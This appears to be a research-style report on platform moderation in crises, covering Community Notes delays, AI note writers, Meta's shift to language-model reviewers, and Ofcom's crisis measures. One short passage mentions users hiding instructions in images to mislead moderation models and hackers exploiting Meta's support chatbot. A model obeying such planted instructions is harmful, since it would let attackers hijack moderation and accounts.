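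Meta built its Community Notes system on X's public code. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion that Meta requested, explains that the software infers people's viewpoints entirely from their past ratings, without information about which party they support or what a note is about. An expert told the Board that if contributors in some country mostly disagreed about a football star, the software could learn that division instead of the political one. A note could then win agreement from both sides of the football dispute even if most of its supporters belonged to one side of a war.

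A simplified example shows why notes take longer to appear when an event is contested. Suppose contributors fall into two groups, and the software shows a note once 60% of the ratings from each group are "helpful". After an attack, a post claims that the attacker was a migrant, and a contributor writes a note saying that no evidence supports this. Group A gives the note 30 ratings an hour, 90% of them "helpful". Group B gives it 10 an hour, and for the first two hours only 30% of them are "helpful". The police then deny the rumour, and 80% of group B's new ratings are "helpful".

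| Time since the note was written | "Helpful" ratings, group A | "Helpful" ratings, group B | All "helpful" ratings | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 54 of 60 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | No |
| 3 hours | 81 of 90 (90%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 95 of 120 (79%) | No |
| 4 hours | 108 of 120 (90%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 130 of 160 (81%) | No |
| 5 hours | 135 of 150 (90%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 165 of 200 (83%) | Yes |

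A note that both groups liked from the start could have appeared after ten ratings, or about 15 minutes. This one takes five hours, including three after the police statement, because the early sceptical ratings still count. Contributors could shorten the delay by changing their earlier ratings. But the rule that causes the delay also helps prevent mistakes, since it would have kept a false correction off the post if the rumour had been true and group A had been wrong.

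The rule about sources can cause a further delay, because in the first hour there may be nothing reliable to link to. Meta also has no way to mark a post as urgent for its contributors. Its software orders the notes awaiting ratings by how recent they are and how many views the post has. When a note appears on Facebook or Instagram, Meta does not demote the post, but it notifies people who had already reposted or commented on it.

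### How long notes take and how many appear

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health-related posts on X. The median time from the post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and contributors took a median of 7.2 more hours to reach a verdict. These medians add up to 17.6 hours, which is only a rough guide to a typical total. Contributors never reached a verdict on 87.9% of the notes.

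Studies cited by the Oversight Board found a similar problem across all topics. In one covering the four years to January 2025, 87.7% of proposed notes stayed at "Needs More Ratings" and 8.3% became visible, after an average delay of 26 hours. In another, the average time from post to visible note was 65.7 hours. A few notes that take many days can raise an average considerably, so notes on prominent posts may have appeared much faster.

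Many of the hidden notes were unnecessary or poor, so a low publication rate partly reflects selectivity. A better test is whether good notes appear. The Board cites a study of misleading posts for which contributors had proposed accurate notes. On 74% of those posts, users never saw the notes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the system, that figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and concerns the 2024 US election. Elections divide contributors more than most subjects do, so the share may be lower for other topics.

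*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes written later tended to take longer to become visible (a correlation of 0.86) and that a smaller share of them succeeded (−0.51). One likely reason is that fewer contributors come across old posts, but harder claims may also take longer both to research and to agree on.

A visible note can still disappear if later ratings change the result. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 13,202 notes, or 30.2% of those displayed, later disappeared. Notes on politics and health were more likely to disappear, while notes on posts with pictures or video were less likely to. Some of these disappearances may have been improvements, since a note written in the first hours can turn out to be wrong.

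### What a late note can still change

Miller and colleagues cite one study that found reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another that found notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. The 46% figure covers only reposts made after the note, so a note's effect on a post's total spread depends on how much of the sharing is still to come when the note appears.

The half-life formula used earlier for late reviews gives a rough idea. Applied to reposts, with a note that cuts later ones by 46%, it becomes:

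overall reduction = 46% × 2^(−delay ÷ half-life)

| Delay before the note | Half-life of 2 hours | Half-life of 6 hours | Half-life of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 23% | 37% | 43% |
| 17.6 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 28% |
| 26 hours | Less than 0.1% | 2% | 22% |
| 65.7 hours | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% | 7% |

These are calculations, not measurements, and they assume that a note is equally effective whenever it appears. They also help explain why some studies find a large effect on noted posts while others conclude that notes do little to reduce misinformation overall. The shorter half-lives are probably more realistic for breaking events, as the rapid spread of the Charlie Kirk videos suggests. A note that appears after 17.6 hours could still help people who search for the event the next day, or stop a rumour from returning a week later.

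### Corrections during the UK riots

Both kinds of correction were in use during the riots that followed the Southport attack in 2024. Meta told the Oversight Board that fact-checkers had rated "several pieces of content" containing a false name for the attacker. It said it labelled those posts, stopped recommending them and demoted them in followers' feeds, all "within hours" of their appearance. The Board contrasted this with research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate on five high-profile X accounts that had spread false information about the attack. Of the 1,060 posts these accounts shared between 29 July and 5 August, only one had a Community Note. The accounts received over 430 million views.

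Meta's account is plausible, because the police soon disputed the rumours and a false name is easy to search for. But "several" posts could be a tiny share of the total. The Board did not know what percentage of false posts fact-checkers had reviewed, and Meta did not say how many people saw the posts before the labels appeared.

The X figure has a clear denominator, but it doesn't measure how often notes failed, because the researchers chose accounts known for spreading falsehoods and the 1,060 posts presumably included opinions and true statements that needed no correction. The count also leaves out notes that contributors wrote but most users never saw. Demos, a British think tank, reached a similar conclusion to the campaign group. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* quotes Demos's finding that notes "failed to mitigate" the false information behind the riots, partly because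 they were largely invisible to users.

The comparison favours fact-checking only weakly, because it relies on a company's description of its successes on one platform and a critic's selection of accounts on another. Neither system had much time. By 30 July, the day after the attack, posts on X claiming or speculating that the attacker was a Muslim, migrant, refugee or foreigner had at least 27 million impressions, according to an analysis by the academic Marc Owen Jones that the Board cites. Posts criticising that speculation had more than 13 million. Many people had therefore seen the rumour before a fact-checker could cite the police, although ordinary users were already challenging it without any label.

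The Board asked Meta to keep comparing the speed, accuracy and volume of user-written notes and professional fact-checks in such emergencies. To compare them fairly, Meta would need a random sample of false posts from each system and the number of views each post had before its first correction.

### Notes written by AI

X has tried to shorten the first part of the delay by letting software write notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. X opened its system to AI writers that September. Keeping people as raters slows the process, but a model that both wrote and approved notes could publish its own mistakes.

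From 2 to 29 June 2026, X's own Community Writer, the largest AI writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became visible, but its notes received 22% of ratings, according to Miller and colleagues. Its note came first on 60% of the posts where it competed with another writer. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had only AI-written ones, so many of them might have had no correction without AI writers. These are X's own figures for all subjects, not just breaking events, and the team deliberately kept the system unchanged during that month.

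X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit according to its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated unhelpful) ÷ all notes counted

The count excludes notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers average only 1.4% by this measure, which is the 10.4% of their notes that raters find helpful minus the 9.0% they find unhelpful. This shows that the limit is demanding, but it doesn't show that people write worse notes about the same posts, since AI writers can choose posts where agreement looks likely.

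*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared 1,614 notes from an AI writer, which its researchers ran on X from November 2025 to January 2026, with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The comparison used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored significantly higher for helpfulness. The researchers needed this restriction because X's design made AI and human notes arrive at different times. AI writers are not always quicker than people; Miller and colleagues mention one outside system that submitted its notes later.

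Some features of the Community Writer suit a surge. It takes the newest posts first within each priority level, tries again after 45 minutes if it reached a post very early, and may revise an unsuccessful note after one hour and again after three. Other features could make it less useful in a surge. Posts with the most user requests for a note get the highest priority, but requests take time to build up. The software also avoids posts with too few views to attract ten ratings, which could exclude the same local falsehoods that review queues overlook. It may also write nothing if it can't find adequate sources, which is sensible when the facts are unknown but leaves the post uncorrected in the first hour.

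Even when notes are written faster, people still have to rate them. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that contributors and AI writers submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. These figures imply that total ratings grew by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 = 1.03). Even so, the number of notes visible on X each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. The Community Writer also saves raters' time by deleting notes that are doing badly.

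Adding raters would not get every hidden note published. Of the notes marked "Needs More Ratings", 54% have fewer than ten ratings, so the other 46% have enough raters but not enough agreement. During a riot or a war, notes on the most contested claims are likely to be in that second group. Since February 2026, X has let contributors suggest changes to notes drafted by its chatbot Grok, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes. If rewording a note persuades some sceptical raters, this could reduce disagreement as well as delay.

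### Notes in countries at war

In March 2026 the Oversight Board advised Meta not to introduce Community Notes in countries in a crisis or a long conflict. Besides the delays, it feared that armed groups or governments could coordinate ratings to promote propaganda, and that people without a safe internet connection could not take part. A misleading note about an ethnic or religious group could also lead to violence. The Board based much of its assessment on research about X because Meta had published little data about its own system.

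Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, commits the company to reporting to the Board on its criteria as the program expands. It acknowledges the Board's view that Meta should not launch notes in a country until it has adequately reduced the risks, but names no country that Meta will leave out.

Choosing countries carefully would not prevent sudden events from causing problems. Britain would probably have passed most tests of stability on 28 July 2024, the day before the Southport attack. If Meta had already replaced its British fact-checkers with notes, it would have had no one under contract to rate the false name two days later. The Board cites media reports that Meta has renewed its contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States for 2026, but with less funding.

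## Can large language models replace reviewers in an unfamiliar event?

X lets software draft Community Notes, but people decide which ones appear. Meta has gone further and given large language models some of its reviewers' work. When news breaks, these models have a clear advantage over older classifiers because staff can write a new rule in plain words and the model can apply it within minutes. But the model still needs accurate information about the event, and Meta's announcements include no results for events that were new to its models.

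### Applying a rule written that afternoon

A platform moderates with a language model by sending it the rule, any exceptions and some background, followed by the post. The model returns a decision, often with a short reason, and another program acts on that decision as it would on a classifier's score. Staff can change what the language model catches by editing the text of the rule, whereas engineers usually have to collect new labelled examples and retrain a classifier to change what it catches.

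Suppose a chemical warehouse catches fire in a port town. At 2 p.m. the fire service tells nearby residents to stay indoors, but posts are urging them to go to the stadium, where buses are supposedly waiting. The platform's staff write an emergency rule:

> Until 8 p.m., remove posts that urge people in the port district to go against the fire service's latest instructions. Leave up posts that quote bad advice to correct it, and eyewitness accounts that give no advice. Send unclear cases to a reviewer.

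Below the rule they paste the 2 p.m. instruction. The table shows how a capable model might handle four invented posts.

| Post | What the decision depends on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Buses are leaving from the stadium, get there now" | The fire service's instruction | Removed, correctly |
| "There are no buses at the stadium. Stay inside" | Recognising a correction | Left up, correctly |
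| A photo of parked buses with the caption "Finally!" | Where and when someone took the photo | Sent to a reviewer, or wrongly left up |
| "Smoke is getting into our flat, so we're driving to my mum's" | Whether describing your own escape counts as advice | Unpredictable, because the rule doesn't say |

A classifier could not enforce this rule without labelled posts about similar advice, and a keyword filter for "stadium" would remove the correction along with the rumour. The model can handle both from the text alone. The last post shows a gap in the rule. Staff could find this gap by first trying a draft on 60 real posts, and ten reviewers could check the results in about six minutes.

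At 3.30 p.m. the wind changes, and the fire service tells residents to leave by bus from the stadium. The first post is now correct. If staff take 20 minutes to update the background and people post the new advice 2,000 times an hour, the software will wrongly remove about 670 of those posts.

### Missing and false information

A model's training ends before it goes into use, so its training data contains nothing about an attack that happened this morning. Without current information about the event, the model may treat a true report as false because the report conflicts with that older data. Meta's assistant made this kind of mistake in 2024, when some of its answers denied that anyone had shot at Donald Trump.

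Staff can give the model a summary, but they have to write it and keep it up to date. The alternative is retrieval, where software searches for current pages and adds them to the model's input. Those pages may be wrong in the first hours of an event. On the day after the Southport attack, a search for the attacker's name would have found the false one. If twenty sites had copied that name from one post, the model would have received twenty pages that agreed only because they shared a source.

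Staff could limit retrieval to a source they trust. That works well for the fire, where the fire service sets the instructions, but much less well in a war, where the official source may belong to one of the armies.

A platform might also have the model pass uncertain cases to people. But a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence, as the test with medical exam questions showed. Larger models may do better than the small ones tested, but a false early report could produce the same error in any model, because the material it receives appears to settle the question.

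Users can also design posts to mislead the model, for example by hiding instructions in an image. In May 2026, hackers exploited another of Meta's AI tools, its customer support chatbot, to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Infobae's *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report.

### One mistake across thousands of posts

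A single model tends to repeat the same mistake on similar posts, while a thousand reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose an event produces 40 separate claims, each repeated in 5,000 posts, and that the reviewers as a group and the model are both wrong 5% of the time. Both would then make 10,000 wrong decisions out of 200,000. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, about 250 fall on each claim. The model's mistakes could instead cover every post on two claims and none on the other 38.

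If one of those two claims is the correct evacuation advice, the model removes it almost everywhere. With independent reviewers, about 95% of the posts containing that advice would stay up. Real reviewers are not fully independent because they follow the same guidance. At Meta, for example, the specialists who examined the UK riot images reached the same decision as the company's software. But a language model is more likely than human reviewers to make identical decisions, and it decides faster.

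This kind of mistake is also easier to find and fix. Checking ten posts on each claim takes only 400 reviews, which 100 reviewers could finish in four minutes. Once they find the problem, one edit to the rule or background can correct all 5,000 decisions. With human reviewers, the platform would have to brief everyone on shift and hope they all read the message. This advantage depends on having people available to do the checking.

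### Chatbots as checkers of breaking news

Deciding whether a claim is true is harder than applying a rule to it. The version of Grok that invented a missile strike on Tel Aviv is now old, and newer systems with search can do much better. In one comparison, raters found AI-written Community Notes more helpful than human ones. But helpfulness ratings don't directly measure accuracy, and an AI note writer can skip a post if it can't find good sources, while someone asking a chatbot whether a bomb has gone off nearby wants an answer immediately.

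In the first hour, the correct answer is often that nobody knows yet. Of 100 circulating claims that are later confirmed or disproved, one chatbot might answer all 100 and get 70 right, while another answers only 50 and gets 45 right. The first gives 30 wrong answers and the second gives five. The second is safer for claims about who carried out an attack, but a test that counts every refusal as a mistake would rank it lower.

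A model may also be unable to tell from footage alone whether an explosion happened today. It can look for landmarks, shadows or signs of AI generation, and with the right tools it can search for older copies. A copy from 2019 would show that the clip is old, but if the search finds nothing, the clip may be new or the search may have missed the original.

A language model might be more useful for choosing what people check. With the fake Haifa video, for example, a model could have read the sceptical comments and moved the post up the fact-checkers' queue without having to decide whether Haifa was in ruins.

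### Meta's replacement of reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. The announcement doesn't name the technology, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are built on large language models. Meta promised that people would still make the most complex decisions and have a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published the same week, says the company will move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology has consistently beaten its existing systems in all its tests.

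The change then moved quickly. The Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review, and that Meta wanted to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Accounts of that report disagree on when the first half was replaced. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025, while Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* says "this year", meaning 2026. The 2026 date fits better with Meta's page from March of that year, which still described the company as experimenting. The Financial Times's sources said the change could save billions of dollars a year, but Meta said its aim was to use the technology better, not to lower costs.

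Meta says that in its own tests since March, its language models have made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and caught 10% more actual violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the published accounts don't explain what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered, and that no outsider has verified the figures.

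The March announcement gives more specific results, again from Meta's own tests. The new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and cut user reports about impersonation of the most imitated celebrities by more than 80%. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These are large improvements, but these problems occur every day, so Meta has many past examples for training and testing. The company also says the systems can respond faster to real-world events, but gives no figure for that.

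Language coverage could matter more in a crisis. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and that it can add capacity in any of them when needed. In the earlier example, 50 reviewers who read the local language faced a backlog of nearly five days. A model that handled that language well could clear much of the backlog in hours.

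In their response, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) also saw potential benefits, including better moderation and fewer wrongful removals, if the systems meet Meta's goals. But a model that can process a language may not moderate it accurately. In its earlier paper on automation, the Board had warned against judging models by their results in English, or by averages that give English too much weight. It questioned whether a model trained mainly on machine-translated English could follow humour or cultural references in Amharic, which tens of millions of Ethiopians speak.

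### What the averages leave out

A model can make fewer mistakes overall and still remove more permitted posts. Suppose Meta tests 1,000 posts, of which 200 break a rule, and counts both missed violations and wrongful removals as mistakes:

| | Reviewers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 160 | 176 (10% more) |
| Violations missed | 40 | 24 |
| Permitted posts wrongly removed | 60 | 63 |
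| All mistakes | 100 | 87 (13% fewer) |

The model matches both of Meta's percentages but wrongly removes three more posts than the reviewers do. With other starting figures, wrongful removals would fall. Meta would have to report the two kinds of mistake separately to show whether wrongful removals rose or fell.

The averages are even less informative about new events. Suppose the overall error rates are still 10% for reviewers and 8.7% for the model, and 1% of the test posts come from unfamiliar events. The model could be wrong about 40% of those posts and still reach its average by being wrong about 8.4% of the rest. Reviewers would probably find the unfamiliar posts harder too, but if their error rate on them were 20%, the model would still be wrong twice as often.

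In the earlier example of a six-hour surge, two-thirds of the posts arriving for review concern the event. The model's error rate then rises to about 29%, and the reviewers' to about 17%, so the model does much worse than the reviewers on the day of the attack, although it does better on average. These error rates are invented, and the real result could go the other way. Meta's averages are compatible with either result.

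Meta may also have changed models since some of the tests. It had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Financial Times. Neither The Decoder nor Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* says which model produced the 13% and 10% figures. A different model can make different mistakes under the same written rule, so Meta would need to repeat any test on unfamiliar events after each switch.

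### Employees' accounts

People inside Meta describe the change less favourably. One told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Others said the company had too few measures of performance, a claim Meta rejects. In November 2026, several employees told The Guardian that the software often misunderstands context, especially outside English. They also described "skeleton teams" after job cuts that eliminated half or two-thirds of the staff in some groups.

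One Meta employee tried to discuss a problem with a moderation team and found that the whole team no longer existed, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*. The cuts reached not only contractors but also full-time staff who handled complex cases, the people who would write an emergency rule or take an escalated post in a crisis. Meta says it plans to strengthen its specialised team, so a more capable central group could still emerge, but the employees' accounts suggest that by November the company had lost at least some of the old one.

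These witnesses are anonymous, and they may judge the models harshly because colleagues have lost their jobs, but they are also among the few people who can see the mistakes. Their account doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's averages, since the models could be better than reviewers on millions of routine posts and worse on the political and non-English cases that employees hear about.

Staff cuts also reduce the benefit of automation during a surge. The platform with 1,000 reviewers described earlier took 54 hours to clear the backlog from a six-hour surge. A language model now takes half of all its review requests.

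| Time to clear the backlog | All 1,000 reviewers kept | 500 reviewers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Model handles half of all requests | 2.6 hours | 54 hours |
| Model fails on the event, so people review all posts about it | 11 hours | 114 hours |

If the platform keeps its staff, the model almost eliminates the backlog. If it cuts staff in proportion to the work it has automated, the backlog lasts as long as it did before. If the model is unreliable on the new event, the remaining half of the staff must review every post about it, which takes nearly five days. If the platform had automated 90% of the work and cut 90% of the staff, the same failure would create a backlog of about 25 days. In 2020, YouTube and Facebook could bring reviewers back when software proved inadequate. A company that has ended its contracts and closed its teams would first have to recruit and train new people.

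### What the takedown counts can show

The Guardian's report also drew on Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) says the group recorded 657 account removals on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Infobae, relying on the website Tech Times's description of the group's report, says instead that the 657 incidents covered all platforms in 44 countries, and that 514 were on Meta's.

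Even the lower figure is a rise from about 18 incidents a month to 86. However, the tally covers only incidents that one organisation could document, so it can grow because more people have heard of the group. It also doesn't show that each removal was a mistake or that AI caused it. Some cases involved accounts supporting Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, in the days before an election. Meta said most of its removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules.

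Another case shows how easily people can blame the wrong system. On 17 October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings Coalition, an anti-Trump group, for about 90 minutes while the group was holding nearly 3,000 events across the United States. According to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*, Meta apologised and at first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, Meta said a security system had mistaken the account for a bot because an AI tool connected to the account was reading pages at about four times the normal rate. If so, the suspension was not caused by a language model misreading a political post.

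The suspension still did harm at a very bad time for the group, and Meta needed a day to identify the cause of a highly publicised mistake. The delay fits with what employees told The Guardian, that even staff can struggle to trace a decision because language models run alongside older classifiers and thousands of changing factors affect the results.

The older software caused other cases that users blamed on Meta's AI. When the New York Times asked about five disabled accounts, the company said its earlier AI tools had blocked all of them. It admitted two mistakes, including disabling the accounts of Camille Hanson, an English teacher with almost a million followers. Meta had accused her of fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. It restored her accounts after the newspaper's enquiry. Her case shows how hard a wrong decision can be to reverse,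 though it is not evidence of how accurate the new models are. Repro Uncensored's tally includes 296 incidents in which someone reported appealing. Only 98 of these had a documented reply, and nobody knows how many of the replies came from a person. In June 2026 the Oversight Board recommended human review of difficult appeals.

### Cuts at TikTok

TikTok is also reducing its moderation staff, but the role of language models there is less clear. Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare* reported plans in July 2026 to cut about 300 jobs in Ireland, after more than 400 trust and safety staff had left the London office the year before. TikTok's latest EU moderator count covers a period before the Irish cuts. Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026) reported another 250 job cuts in the United States and the closure of the Nashville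 office. TikTok assigns posts to moderators by language rather than region, so cuts in Dublin can affect users far from Ireland.

Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, describes the job cuts as a move to AI-first moderation. TikTok calls them a reorganisation, and Lo, in *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, notes that the company did not attribute the July cuts to AI. TikTok says automated technology made 97% of its removals between January and April 2026. That figure includes all automation, such as classifiers and hash matching, so it doesn't measure how much a language model decides.

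Moderators told The Independent, whose report Capital summarises, that TikTok's software sometimes mistakes hand gestures for guns and stains on walls for blood. They also said it has trouble with emoji combinations that users invent to avoid detection. The first two errors are old problems in image recognition, and a model that used the whole scene might avoid them. The emoji combinations are more like an unfamiliar event, because their meaning is new and someone has to notice it before anyone can add it to a rule.

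### Who labels the next event?

Meta's language models learned partly from past decisions by human reviewers, including, according to Heise, decisions on appeals. This training helps a model apply Meta's rules as Meta's staff do, but it could also lead the model to keep following a rule after it has changed. When Meta relaxed its ban on hostage videos, for example, a model trained on the earlier removals might have kept removing such videos unless the new instruction overrode that training.

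Decisions on appeals are also an uneven sample. A user whose post is removed has a strong reason to appeal, while a harmful post that the software leaves up may produce no complaint. A model trained on appeals therefore learns from more examples of wrongful removals than of missed harm.

As the model takes over more reviews, people produce fewer new labels. Suppose 1,000 posts during an event use a new coded phrase to call for violence. If people review them all, the platform gets 1,000 human labels. If the model reviews a random 90%, the platform still gets 100, which is enough to reveal the phrase. But if people see only the posts that the model classifies with low confidence, and it classifies these posts as harmless with high confidence, the platform may get none. The studies of review queues described earlier found the same danger in sending people only the cases that software selects.

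A language model can apply the new rule without those labels, but the platform needs them to check whether the model is applying it correctly. A small random sample reserved for human reviewers would be enough to start with. Those reviewers must know the language and the place, and they must be on shift. Experienced reviewers have usually learned from thousands of routine decisions. If software makes nearly all of those decisions, it is not obvious how new reviewers will gain that experience.

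Labels also depend on how a company trains the people who write them. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram content views that contained adult nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and review workflows, which affected how people labelled the sample. If better training can change an estimate by roughly half, a model trained on the older labels may have learned their mistakes.

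Meta now plans to use AI to help measure how common violations are, which could make estimates faster and available in more languages. But if the measuring model misses the same violations as the enforcing model, the estimates can leave them out. Suppose the enforcing model misses 200 posts that break a rule. If the measuring model also misses 150 of them, the company's figures will show only 50 violating posts left up. People who label a random sample without seeing either model's answer could find violations that both models missed.

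### A fair test

A platform could test a language model during real events in shadow mode. The model judges incoming posts but cannot remove them, and engineers record its decisions while reviewers and existing software continue as usual. The model and the reviewers should get the same rule and background information at the same time. If the model instead got background that staff had tidied up a week later, the test would leave out the hardest part of the job, which is judging posts before the facts are clear.

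The test posts should be a random sample of everything about the event, including posts that nobody reported or flagged, with enough in each language to give separate results. Specialists with time and local knowledge would then decide the correct answers. Meta says it compares its models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. That is a sensible start, but on the two UK riot images a model could have agreed perfectly with Meta's specialists and still left up both posts that the Oversight Board ordered removed, so some of the correct answers should come from outside the company.

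For factual claims, the specialists should record both what a careful person could have concluded at the time and what turned out to be true. If a model removed a witness's true report because the police had wrongly denied it, the decision fit the evidence available but still silenced the witness. A single combined answer would hide whether the error came from the model or from its information.

The platform should compare four arrangements: the existing classifier, the model alone, reviewers working at their normal speed, and reviewers who can see the model's answer. The last may work best, but it could also do worse than reviewers alone if people in a hurry accept the model's answer without checking it. The platform should report missed harm and wrongful removals separately for each hour, weighted by the number of views affected. It should also report the largest group of similar posts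 that the model got wrong and how long staff took to notice.

Above all, the test needs many events. Ten thousand posts from one riot give a precise result for that riot but little information about the next one. If a model fails badly in one event out of five, a test of three events has a 51% chance (0.8³) of including no failure. With ten events, the chance falls to 11%. Labelling 400 posts from each of ten events, at five minutes a post, would take about 333 hours, or 667 if two people label every post independently. The cost would be trivial for a company that expects to save billions of dollars a year. Waiting for ten suitable events would take longer, and the company would have to keep enough experienced reviewers until the results were in.

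## What do regulators require of platforms in a crisis?

Under Britain's online safety codes, many platforms have been expected to plan for crises since 2 November 2026. Ofcom published the crisis measures on 9 June, nearly two years after the riots that followed the Southport attack. Each company decides when a crisis has begun, then follows its own written plan. The EU's Digital Services Act instead lets the European Commission order the largest platforms to act. Neither set of rules sets a deadline in hours or a minimum number of people who must be available to check posts.

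### Ofcom's definition of a crisis

Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation involving "a serious threat to public safety in the UK". The threat must also be linked to a significant increase in certain illegal content, or content harmful to children, on the company's own service. Such content may have helped cause the threat, as in the 2024 riots, or may result from it. Ofcom's *Stopping illegal content going viral in a crisis* (2026) gives the example of a livestreamed terrorist attack. Local events can qualify, as can overseas events that seriously threaten public safety in the UK.

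The measures cover illegal content involving terrorism, hate, harassment, threats and abuse, and foreign interference. For children, they also cover abuse, hate and violent content that may be legal for adults to see. Several respondents to Ofcom's consultation wanted to add natural disasters, pandemics and misinformation. Ofcom replied that the Online Safety Act lets it write codes only about illegal content and content harmful to children.

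Ofcom's definition leaves out much of what goes wrong in a breaking event. In the earlier example of a chemical fire, a false post sending residents to a stadium could get people hurt, but it would probably not count towards a crisis. Full Fact told Ofcom that the offence of sending a false communication doesn't cover people who don't know their claim is false. Many of those who repeated the wrong name for the Southport attacker presumably believed it. A crisis plan written to Ofcom's definition might not cover that rumour, though it would cover the calls for violence that the rumour led to.

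### Which services the measures cover

Ofcom expects a written crisis protocol from large services with at least a medium risk of one of these harms, and from smaller services only if the risk is high. A service counts as large if it has more than seven million monthly users in the UK. Some respondents said that small community sites couldn't afford the work. Ofcom still included high-risk small services because illegal material often appears on small services before it spreads to bigger ones.

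The second measure, a dedicated channel through which law enforcement can contact a company during a crisis, applies only to large services with a medium or high risk. Extending it to small services could have left the police managing hundreds of new channels.

Both measures cover only services on which users share content with one another. Ofcom left out search engines because it found limited evidence that they spread illegal content as quickly or as widely. The measures cover an AI chatbot only if it lets users share content with one another and meets the same tests of size and risk.

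The measures are recommendations in a code of practice. A company that follows them counts as complying with the related duties in the Act, and one that doesn't must meet those duties in some other way. Ofcom sent the amendments to the government in June, and Parliament then had 40 days to reject them. According to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's record of the Act's progress, Ofcom issued the final versions on 12 October and they took effect on 2 November. These dates fit the 21-day interval in Ofcom's *Draft amendments No 2 to the Illegal content Codes of Practice*.

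### Before, during and after

Before a crisis, a company has to write a protocol that lists the warning signs it will watch and says how often it will check that they are still the right ones. Ofcom suggests signs such as information from the police, news reports, warnings from charities and a rise in complaints, but the company chooses which to use. The protocol must also describe a crisis team that includes people senior enough to make decisions quickly, and set out what the company will do to reduce the risks.

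Once the company determines that a crisis is happening or likely, it should bring in the team and start those steps "as soon as reasonably practicable". Ofcom's examples include moving reviewers to the event, giving them new guidance, searching for keywords and having people look through trending posts. None of these is compulsory. A large service should also open its channel to the police at this point.

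When the crisis is over, or after 90 days if that comes first, the company must review how well the protocol worked and record its key decisions. It doesn't have to publish the review or send it to Ofcom, though Ofcom can ask for it.

These measures cost little. Ofcom's estimates add up to between £14,400 and £47,000 for a large service to write the protocol, train the team, set up the police channel and review one crisis, and between £2,400 and £8,200 for a small service. These figures don't include extra reviewers, because Ofcom expects companies to redeploy the ones they have. Ofcom relies on an existing measure under which companies should consider outside events when staffing moderation. In the six-hour surge described earlier, moving reviewers between queues would help with posts about the attack, but the total backlog would still reach 540,000.

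### Objections about speed

The think tank Demos asked Ofcom to make companies respond within eight hours, citing research showing that harmful content peaks in the first hours of a crisis. Ofcom accepted that evidence and made its wording about prompt action more explicit, but said there was too little evidence to set one time limit for every service.

The larger problem is that a company has to act promptly only after it has determined that a crisis exists or is likely. In 2024 Meta designated the UK a high-risk location eight days after the Southport attack. A company that took that long to recognise a crisis, then called in its team within an hour, would have met the requirement to deploy promptly. Ofcom could still ask whether it had been monitoring its warning signs properly.

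An eight-hour limit counted from the company's own decision would have the same weakness. It would also be slow for a fast-moving feed. After eight hours, a post with a half-life of two hours has only 6% of its views still to come, and one with a half-life of six hours has 40%, by the formula used earlier. A deadline would work better if it started from a physical event that outsiders can date, as with the automatic triggers suggested earlier for Meta's protocol.

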